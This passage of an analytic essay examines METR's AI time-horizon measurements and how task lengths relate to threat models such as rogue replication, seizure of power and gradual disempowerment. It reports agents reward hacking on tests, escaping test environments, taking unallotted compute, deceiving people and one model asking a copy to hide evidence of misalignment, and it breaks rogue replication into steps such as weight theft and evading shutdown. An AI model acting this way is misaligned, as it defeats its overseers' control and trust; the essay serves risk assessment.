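To locate an agent's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails. In early 2026, it began to run out of such tasks for the best models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. If a model completes most of those tasks, its horizon is longer than they take, and METR has to extrapolate the fitted curve to estimate it.

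The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The upper limit of its horizon on TH1 was more than 20 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR considered this likely to be noise from limited data. The additional long tasks in TH1.1 brought the upper limit down to about 12 hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the new set as well. Lee gives its horizon as 12 hours, with an interval of five to 66 hours. The estimate was twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Lee therefore thinks the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

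Suppose that all 31 long tasks in TH1.1 took eight hours and that b is 0.6. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 20 of them, and an agent with a 64-hour horizon would complete about 27. A fourfold difference in horizon would therefore change the result by about seven tasks.

In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes a weekend of excitement on social media, where some people asked whether AI was "taking off". The result is strong evidence that the model was better than its predecessors at METR's tasks, but it doesn't show precisely how much better, because the horizon could be 20 hours or 100.

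### Scoring runs in which the agent cheats

An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing the work. If a program checks the answer, the agent may find the file that contains the expected result, or change the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR can count such a run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success.

An agent might solve 40% of a batch of four-hour tasks honestly, cheat on 20% and fail the other 40%. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 50% if METR drops the runs with cheating, and 60% if METR counts cheating as success. With b at 0.6, and judging only by these tasks, the agent's horizon would be about two and a half hours at a 40% success rate, four hours at 50% and nearly six and a half hours at 60%.

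METR obtained three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not regard the figures as robust. None of the three scoring methods is clearly right for a threat model. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the agent could do if it had to work honestly, because a run spent cheating doesn't show whether it could have solved the task. Counting it as success would credit the agent with programming skill it may not have, although finding a hole in the testing software is itself a skill that an AI would need to escape its developer's control.

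### The longer tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with a new task set, TH2. Newsroom America reports that TH2 adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set and includes more open-ended work, some of which calls for judgment. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

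Longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, because the best models still fail some of them. They also make it harder to measure how long people take. METR can pay several people to spend an hour on a task, but a two-month task would need several people for two months each, and perhaps half of them would fail. METR therefore has to rely more on estimates as tasks get longer. The update by Kinniment and colleagues has an appendix on how they estimated difficulty and timed people.

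On the chart METR first published, task lengths doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America says they doubled every four months on that chart, a figure close to the rate of recent years. Much of the confusion about METR's trend comes from mixing up these two rates.

### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. They replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a flexible curve built from joined pieces. The spline can be flat in some places and steep in others, but it can never go down, so longer tasks never count as easier on average. All 26 AI systems share the same spline.

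The spline is close to a straight line except in the flat stretch. There, an AI whose horizon grows from four minutes to 15 may have improved only slightly, although the chart shows almost two doublings.

The reanalysis tested whether the more flexible curve was just fitting noise. It divided the task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. It scored the predictions in 12 ways, and the flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

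Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a more detailed model that gives each task its own difficulty, based on which AI systems solved it. It corrects another weakness of the simple curve, which treats repeated runs of a task as independent. If they were independent, an AI would get the same result on every run of a task in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%. Eight runs of one task are therefore much weaker evidence than single runs of eight different tasks.

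Growth in the time horizon didn't slow down when models left the flat stretch, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, about nine months later, the horizon on TH1.1 rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling every 3.7 months. A slowdown had been possible because most of the earlier growth, from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, took place on the flat stretch. A trend that starts with GPT-4 might therefore have been too steep for the tasks that came next.

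The reanalysis also estimated each system's overall ability at the tasks without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's original horizons, so METR's chart may show relative ability at software tasks well even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian think that if difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the logarithm of time, we shouldn't call such an estimate a time horizon.

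Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. Each doubling of the time horizon may be a different gain in capability, whereas each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. On his view, the chart can't settle whether AI is improving exponentially or whether a particular model was a big leap. This is a good objection to treating the chart's slope as the speed of AI progress in general. It matters less for predicting when agents will complete month-long software tasks, as long as the relation between task length and difficulty stays the same.

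### Extrapolating to a month and a year

From 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours is a factor of 10.4, or 3.4 doublings. From 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours is a factor of 125, or seven doublings. How long these take depends on which part of the trend continues. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast based on TH1.1, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. The long-run rate is about one every seven months. If we start with Mythos Preview at 16 hours in May 2026, the dates are:

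| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 12 months, May 2027 | 24 months, May 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 25 months, June 2028 | 49 months, June 2030 |

The original paper projected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the slower rate in the table gives May 2028, slightly before that range. People who follow the field closely have also underestimated recent growth. In January 2026, the Planned Obsolescence author, who works at METR, predicted how good AI would be at software engineering by the end of the year, and within about a month she found her forecasts much too conservative.

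The starting point is almost as uncertain as the rate. Mythos Preview's 16 hours is a lower limit, and if its true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the table comes one doubling time earlier. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from five hours to 66, covers 3.7 doublings, which is more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month.

METR doesn't use release dates when it calculates time horizons, so the exponential trend is a finding rather than a product of the method, and it could change. One reason to expect a slowdown is that recent growth may have come from a source that will run out. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. While reinforcement learning uses a small share of a company's computing power, the company can increase the amount many times over. Once the share is large, the amount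 can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. The forecast was therefore for a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

Progress could also speed up, because AI could make AI research faster. Newsroom America describes a METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If that halved the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8, the step from 16 hours to a working month would take about six months. But the recent trend probably includes some of this effect already, so halving the doubling time would count that part twice. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it removed. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible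 interpretations.

The relation between length and difficulty could also change beyond the measured range. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same straight line. If difficulty levels off there, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply, perhaps because agents must learn things during month-long projects that they don't need for day-long ones, horizons could stall while models keep getting better.

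Even if the trend holds on METR's tasks, it may not hold for other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easy to reward a model for correct ones. Progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rates on the company's own research work rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can treat these groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's curve through the two success rates for each month. This gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months.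 The calculation is crude because each curve has only two points and the task lengths are themselves estimates. If the same rate continued, OpenAI's agents would reach a 50% horizon of one working month on this kind of work around May 2029, two years later than the fast extrapolation from METR's tasks.

Using OpenAI's data, Naam looks at 80% success rather than 50% and finds that from June to October the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He thinks the gap is widening. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, and the 50% figures show faster growth over seven months. But at both success rates, the horizon on real research work is much shorter than the one on METR's tasks, so a date for a one-month horizon means little without the kind of work and the success rate.

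## Which takeover routes are matched to which task lengths

We can't use a forecast of a one-month horizon to predict when AI becomes dangerous unless we know which threat models require month-long tasks. Anthropic and METR have both linked task lengths to threat models, and in 2025 METR used such a link to argue that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to bring about a takeover soon. For an open seizure of power, the best available way to estimate the required task length is to compare the likely steps with the rungs of Ngo's ladder.

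### Anthropic's two- to eight-hour checkpoint

METR tested models for dangerous autonomy before it developed the time-horizon measure. In 2024 it ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o on 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general research and computer use. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), METR intended the tasks as prerequisites for threat models such as self-proliferation (also called rogue replication) and faster AI research. METR compared the agent with people given different time limits, much as Ngo had proposed, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Such comparisons can rank models, but a company also needs a threshold for deciding when to act.

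AI companies first set such thresholds for replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed replication as a capability that requires safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint, which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint committed Anthropic to testing the model further and preparing stronger safeguards sooner, but did not automatically bring those safeguards into force.

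Task length is a practical early warning because a company can test for it with a fixed set of tasks, whereas a realistic test of replication would require letting a model deal with real banks and server companies. A few hours of programming is also much easier than running an independent operation, so the company should have some time to prepare.

Models crossed this range of task lengths quickly. GPT-5's 50% horizon was just above two hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6's reached 12 hours six months later. A model with a given 50% horizon may not be able to do a wide range of tasks of that length, but a checkpoint that models pass within months gives little warning. Anthropic now defines its threshold for AI research by an effect, two years of progress in one year, rather than by a task length.

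### METR's argument from horizons to low risk

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released in November 2025, gives a full argument for inferring a low risk of takeover from a time horizon. METR looked for two precursors of takeover rather than assessing takeover directly, because the necessary capabilities seemed far off. The first is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, or otherwise sets off a rapid acceleration of AI progress. The second is rogue replication. If AI systems can do neither, METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low overall, though it allows that there may be other routes.

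The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. To cover whatever OpenAI might develop over the next six months, METR made projections from many plausible growth rates and starting horizons drawn from its data, and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of these projections gave a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating its data would stay below 20 hours, and considered even 20 hours too short for either precursor.

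An agent with a 20-hour horizon would fail more than half the time at longer tasks, such as recreating a Flash video game by playing it. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than one time in five at day-long tasks. METR also expected agents to do worse in real settings than on its tests. Earlier agents had solved hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

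METR then considered each precursor. It expected that reviewing, correcting and understanding an AI's code would take more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas. That alone would keep the speed-up below tenfold unless AI did nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. Rogue replication would require an agent to keep its resources while police and fraud investigators looked for it, which METR expected to take far more complex operations and greater reliability. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents would pose a very low risk of takeover over the next six months if progress stayed on trend.

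The conclusion did not depend on the exact horizon. When METR counted cheating as success and removed seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to about 5 hours and 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours, and METR still thought this far from concerning. The argument was weaker in other respects. METR relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, for example that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's capabilities, and it could not rule out a sudden jump in capability. It also left out models sabotaging their own developers, a possible route to takeover that needs neither precursor, because it had trouble deciding which kinds of sabotage to include.

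METR had made a similar argument about GPT-5 in August 2025. That assessment covered future models as long as they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3. METR later saw that this was close to circular, because the condition limited the capability gains whose danger METR was assessing. The November evaluation used a six-month period instead. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August called the GPT-5 assessment a big step forward, but warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

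In its November evaluation, METR gave a level it considered too low to be dangerous, but not the level at which danger would begin. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), METR's work on GPT-5 put the rough threshold for rogue replication at the ability to do tasks that take weeks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts a working week as 40 hours, so "weeks" means at least 80 hours, two doublings above METR's 20 hours. If task length doubles every four months from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in May 2026, agents would reach 80 hours around February 2027.

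In June 2026 METR could no longer base its judgement on a horizon. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. The treatment of cheating changed the result enormously, as METR (2026) reports:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
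| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

The first figure is below the 20 hours that METR had considered safe in November. The last is more than six working weeks, well past the threshold for rogue replication that Grey and Segerie describe. METR set all three figures aside and relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The trend is weak support for this, because we can't use it to detect a model that departs from it. The other test results matter more, but OpenAI also made the model.

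By then, METR had moved towards assessing whole companies. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November announced regular assessments of loss-of-control risk at each developer, drawing on real-world effects and information from the companies as well as capability tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now advises investigating a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI speeds up its research. A time horizon can provide only partial evidence on each of these questions.

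### The jobs inside rogue replication

Rogue replication consists of several jobs, from earning money to keeping copies running, but a threshold of "weeks" treats it as a single task. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on such jobs separately. According to Grey and Segerie, models could start rented servers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of weakly protected systems. They had trouble with identity checks, realistic security and setting up copies that would last.

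*Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that testers did not think models posed a credible threat of self-replication yet, but thought the full capability could emerge within a few model generations. The models' weak points fit Ngo's prediction in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that by the end of 2025 AI would pass the replication tests of 2023, but would be unable to escape from secure servers or avoid detection if server companies looked for it.

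We can compare these jobs with a time horizon only if we know how long they would take a person. METR has estimated a time for something close to one of them: setting up a language model so that it keeps running through hardware failures would take an expert more than 20 hours. It had not built or timed that task. The other times in this table are rough guesses, not measurements:

| Job | Time for a skilled person | Evidence about AI |
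|---|---|---|
| Passing an identity check | Under an hour, with genuine papers | Unreliable |
| Starting one copy on a rented server | About 8 hours | Models set up basic servers in early tests |
| Earning money from a freelance software job | About 16 hours per job | Within reach of the best models if the job resembles METR's tasks |
| Keeping a copy running through hardware failures | Over 20 hours (METR's estimate, with no upper limit) | Models struggled with lasting deployments in 2025 |
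| Copying weights out of a well-guarded company | Weeks or months | Success only against simple security |
| Responding to an attempt at shutdown | Hours or days each time | Weak at stealth in early 2026 |

Starting a copy, doing one freelance job and making the copy durable would take a person more than 44 hours in total. An agent that saves its work after each step never has to do all three as one task. The step to compare with its horizon is the longest one, making the copy durable. The total affects how long the operation takes and how much it costs.

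The agent still has to succeed at every job. On METR's curve with b set to 0.6, an agent with a 20-hour horizon would succeed at the 8-hour job about 69% of the time, the 16-hour job about 55% of the time and the job of making the copy durable at most 50% of the time. With one attempt at each, it would complete all three at most about 19% of the time, assuming that success at one job doesn't affect the next. Three independent attempts at each job would raise this limit to about 77%. In practice, retries help less than this, because an agent that fails a task once usually fails it again.

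Stealing a well-guarded model's weights is probably the longest task, but some AI systems could skip it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so a rogue copy would not have to escape. If the guesses in the table are about right, the longest task for an open-weight model is making its copies durable, while a model with secret weights must first steal them, which is a weeks-long task. METR's threshold of weeks may also include a margin for unreliability and for people who fight back, since METR stresses both in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

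The time a person needs to pass the identity check is a poor guide to whether an AI can pass it. A person with a passport passes in minutes, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the check as a key step that models can't reliably complete. An AI has no passport and no face to show a camera, and a longer task horizon would not provide either. A human accomplice could solve the problem in minutes.

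It's also hard to assign a length to staying hidden. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the security company Mandiant's finding that in 2025 intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a computer system before detection. This figure doesn't measure task length in METR's sense, because an intruder may spend most of the time waiting. If an agent can deal with each threat to its copies separately, a horizon of hours might be enough. If it must remember how investigators reacted last month and work out what they now suspect, staying hidden becomes one long task with no clear end.

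### Seizing power openly

In an open seizure of power, AI systems would take control of institutions while the people who run them resisted. METR says its two precursors would make a seizure much more plausible, but it does not estimate how long the tasks involved would be. Any match between this route and Ngo's ladder is therefore an inference from his examples.

Winning over an official or a supplier resembles negotiating a business deal, which Ngo classes as a one-day task. Building an organisation and directing its work resembles founding a startup and supervising large projects, which Ngo classes as one-month tasks. A campaign that has to survive setbacks for many months while its opponents change their plans is closer to a one-year task.

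Writing the plan may be one of the easier parts of a takeover. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would write better real-world plans than any individual human across a wide range of fields. He added that a written plan has limited value, because the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and adjust.

Ngo's t compares an AI with one expert, but an AI attempting a takeover would face groups of experts. Suppose a government has 200 security specialists and a month to find and stop a rogue AI. Together they can work 33,400 hours, or nearly 17 working years. The AI has to outdo this team within the month, which makes it roughly a (1 month, 200)-AGI in Ngo's notation. It doesn't need a 17-year horizon, because the specialists work at the same time and know different things. METR's horizon doesn't account for the number of experts, so a longer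 horizon on METR's tasks can't show that an AI could outdo such a team.

The notation also leaves out what each side controls. The 200 specialists might be able to cut off a data centre's power, in which case an AI that outthinks them would still lose its machines. An AI that already ran much of a country's infrastructure might need less skill than its opponents. Byrnes pointed out in his exchange with Ngo that someone who wants to take over the world also gets to pick which avenues to explore. A (t,n)-AGI has to outperform the human experts on most tasks, whereas a takeover might need only one route on which the AI is better than the people opposing it.

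These are the matches so far:

| Task length | Threat | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 hours | Autonomy that calls for further testing | Anthropic's checkpoint of 2024 |
| Up to 20 hours | Too short for rogue replication or a tenfold speed-up of AI research | Judgement by METR, November 2025 |
| More than 20 hours, with no known upper limit | Replication by an open-weight model | Inference from one METR time estimate and rough guesses |
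| 80 hours or more | Rogue replication in general | METR's threshold of "weeks", according to Grey and Segerie |
| One day to one month | Separate steps in a seizure of power | Inference from Ngo's rungs |
| A month or more, against large groups | Open seizure of power | Inference from (t,n)-AGI |

### Unauthorised actions by agents in 2026

Agents with horizons near the top of the table were already acting without permission. In early 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes incidents collected from public reports, the companies' own records and METR's tests. In some of them, agents broke out of their test environments, reached the internet or other machines they were not meant to use, or took computing resources they had not been given. The best public models of the time had horizons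 of roughly 12 to 16 hours on METR's tasks, though these figures are uncertain.

Such incidents show that agents can cross boundaries at horizons well below the level that METR associates with catastrophe, so a company can't take a short horizon as a sign that its agents will stay within their limits. The incidents don't refute METR's earlier judgement that 20 hours was too short for rogue replication, because an agent would need an income, servers and some way to survive a search, as well as a way out of the test environment.

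METR also concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This is easier than rogue replication because the agents would use the company's own machines, so they would not have to earn money, pass an identity check or rent a server. METR did not think the agents could hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down, but it expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

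In the incidents, agents were usually trying to finish a task. METR found that agents facing hard problems routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to succeed or appear to succeed. METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. OpenAI did tell METR about worrying incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misalignment, but these fall far short of the sustained campaign that a takeover would require.

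An experiment at Anthropic suggests why hiding is difficult even for a capable agent. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing an AI trying to evade its monitoring software, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher's notes and brainstorming were private, and METR says Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had monitored those too. The most advanced models rely on written reasoning for hard problems, which a company can read. An agent's chance of staying hidden therefore depends partly on whether it can plan without writing the plan down, and a time horizon does not measure that ability.

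### Whether a long horizon is necessary or sufficient

An agent can have the task horizon that a threat model calls for and still be unable to carry out the scenario, as METR's findings from early 2026 show. On MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and their work is easy to check. They can now complete versions that would take a person weeks, which is the length that METR had reportedly associated with rogue replication. Yet METR found the agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries, and thought them unable to make a rogue deployment robust.

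The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to treating a long horizon as necessary for loss of control. It says that loss of control would probably require AI systems to carry out complex plans over extended periods without help, and that AI agents cannot do this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls autonomy a necessary condition for loss of control. But autonomy doesn't require a long horizon, because an agent can run for weeks without supervision on tasks that would each take a person ten minutes.

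Models can also replicate without being able to complete the longest tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* found that language models, including some small enough to run on consumer hardware, could break into other computers and copy themselves there. The small models presumably have much shorter time horizons than the leading ones. A person who deliberately releases such a system can supply the money, the first machine and the choice of targets. According to the paper, an AI acting on its own initiative faces additional barriers, so the result is a counterexample to the claim that replication always requires the longest tasks, but not to the narrower claim about a rogue AI that has to manage everything itself. Some other harms require only short tasks.

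Task horizons still matter. Suppose a rogue agent has found an income and a server but can't make its software survive a hardware failure. It will lose its copies one by one as machines break down, and having many copies won't help if none of them can fix this problem. The operation can't last until someone does more than 20 hours of connected engineering.

A short horizon is therefore good evidence against a scenario when at least one job in it is long, can't be split up and can't be left to a human helper. The evidence weakens as the horizon approaches the length of that job. METR gave only a minimum of 20 hours for a durable deployment. If the job takes little more than that, the best agents of 2026 already have horizons close to its length, and the main reasons to think they can't replicate on their own are their trouble with identity checks, security and staying hidden. If it takes several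 weeks, their horizons may still be too short.

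## Disempowerment and other harms made of short tasks

Rogue replication and an open seizure of power each include at least one long job. But people might also lose control of their institutions without any AI doing a task longer than a day's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process of this kind, in which no AI has to seek power and each one may do just what its user asks.

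### How institutions could stop needing people

The argument starts from the claim that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests fairly well, for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, these systems need people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Companies need workers, whose wages pay for most of what companies sell. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator depends on police who might refuse an order. Ideas need living followers, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

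AI could end this dependence. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it, which makes AI more likely to replace them. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore the public. In culture, AI systems could produce and spread ideas, including ones that harm the people who hold them.

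Repairing one system can weaken another. If wages collapse, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on the state for money at a time when it no longer needed them. Eventually, people might be unable to influence outcomes or even to afford land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence, so dependence on AI is not enough by itself.

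AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano told a related story in the first half of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure soon. An AI can learn this way which messages make Bob vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. AI would therefore become very good at raising profits or lowering reported crime, eventually by manipulating customers and hiding crimes. People would notice and improve the measures for a while, until the system became too complex for them to correct.

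In Christiano's story, AI systems pursue the wrong goals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose control even if each system follows its instructions. Christiano also uses "short" differently from METR, to refer to how soon anyone can tell whether an action worked, which is close to Cotra's horizon length. An AI with excellent short-term skills and poor long-term judgement fits his story well, so a short time horizon is no reason to think the story less likely.

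### The task length of each step

Neither account gives task lengths. The times in this table are rough guesses:

| Step | Examples of the work | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Answering a customer, checking an invoice, drafting a report | Minutes to a day |
| AI makes business decisions | Choosing a supplier, shortlisting job applicants | Minutes to hours |
| AI produces and selects culture | Writing a song, recommending a video, keeping someone company | Minutes to hours |
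| AI runs parts of the state | Assessing a tax return, deciding a benefits claim | Minutes to hours |
| Institutions lose their reason to serve people | None, because this follows from the earlier steps | No task |
| People can't reverse the change | None, unless AI systems resist | No task |

Some work in the first four rows, such as making a film or drafting a law, takes much longer, but most of the handover could happen before AI can do any of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, likewise lists the level of AI competence for gradual loss of control as "variable".

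### An office with 30-minute decisions

Suppose an office has 20 trained caseworkers who together decide 240 benefits claims a day, 12 each, at 30 minutes per claim. If the claims resembled METR's tasks, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would get about 95% of them right, based on METR's curve with b at 0.6. The office gives the agent simple renewals first, then adds other types of claim one at a time, cutting staff as the agent takes over more of the work.

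Suppose also that a new caseworker needs six months of training and that each trained caseworker can teach one newcomer at a time. If s is the share of decisions that AI makes, rebuilding the full staff takes log₂(1/(1 − s)) rounds of training, rounded up:

| Share of decisions made by AI | Trained staff left | Claims they could decide per day without AI | Time to rebuild the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
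| 0% | 20 | 240 | None |
| 50% | 10 | 120 | 6 months |
| 75% | 5 | 60 | 1 year |
| 95% | 1 | 12 | 2.5 years |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | Nobody is left to teach |

Every decision in the table is a 30-minute task, so the AI's tasks are the same length in every row. The rows differ in the share of tasks the office has handed over and in its ability to take them back. That ability can decline even when the share barely changes. If cheap decisions lead the office to make ten times as many, it would need 200 caseworkers to replace the AI, and one remaining expert would need four years to train them.

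Christiano described the same trap on a larger scale in an interview with AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI employees could stop them from trying to find one.

The share of decisions is a crude measure because some decisions matter more than others. If the last caseworker writes the rules, hears appeals and checks a sample of claims, people may keep a good deal of control even when AI makes 95% of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to tell helpful assistance from a loss of influence. They suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision.

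Critics doubt that people would let the process run to the end. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. It also argues that people would still own the capital, so the likelier result is a few very powerful owners rather than the disempowerment of everyone. It adds that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that speeds the process up but leave out the conflict and organised resistance that could slow or reverse it.

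The office example partly supports each side. At 50%, resistance could restore human decision-making within six months. At 95%, people would have to wait years even if everyone agreed, so the critics' case depends on the alarm coming early. It might not, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only later. On ownership, they cite the English landed aristocracy, which started out rich but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

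### Persuasion in 14 minutes

Persuasion is a short task on which researchers have compared AI directly with experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June 2026 by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at AISI, the University of Oxford and other universities, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

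| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, and still lost by 4.1 points.

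The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. This is close to Christiano's worry, since a shift on a 0–100 scale is easy to measure within minutes but doesn't show whether the person has come closer to the truth.

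In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation with a median length of ten minutes, then could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

By September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, so a trusted friend or an experienced politician might do better than the debaters.

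Because one conversation has little lasting effect, AI's influence on public opinion probably depends on how many conversations it has. The median canvasser in the policy experiment had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. At 14 minutes each, that is about 2,300 hours, more than a working year. Copies of an AI could hold all 10,000 in an afternoon, and each would still be a 14-minute task on METR's measure. The same arithmetic applies to scams, which have so far been limited by the number of people available to run them.

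### Whether replacing a role requires longer tasks

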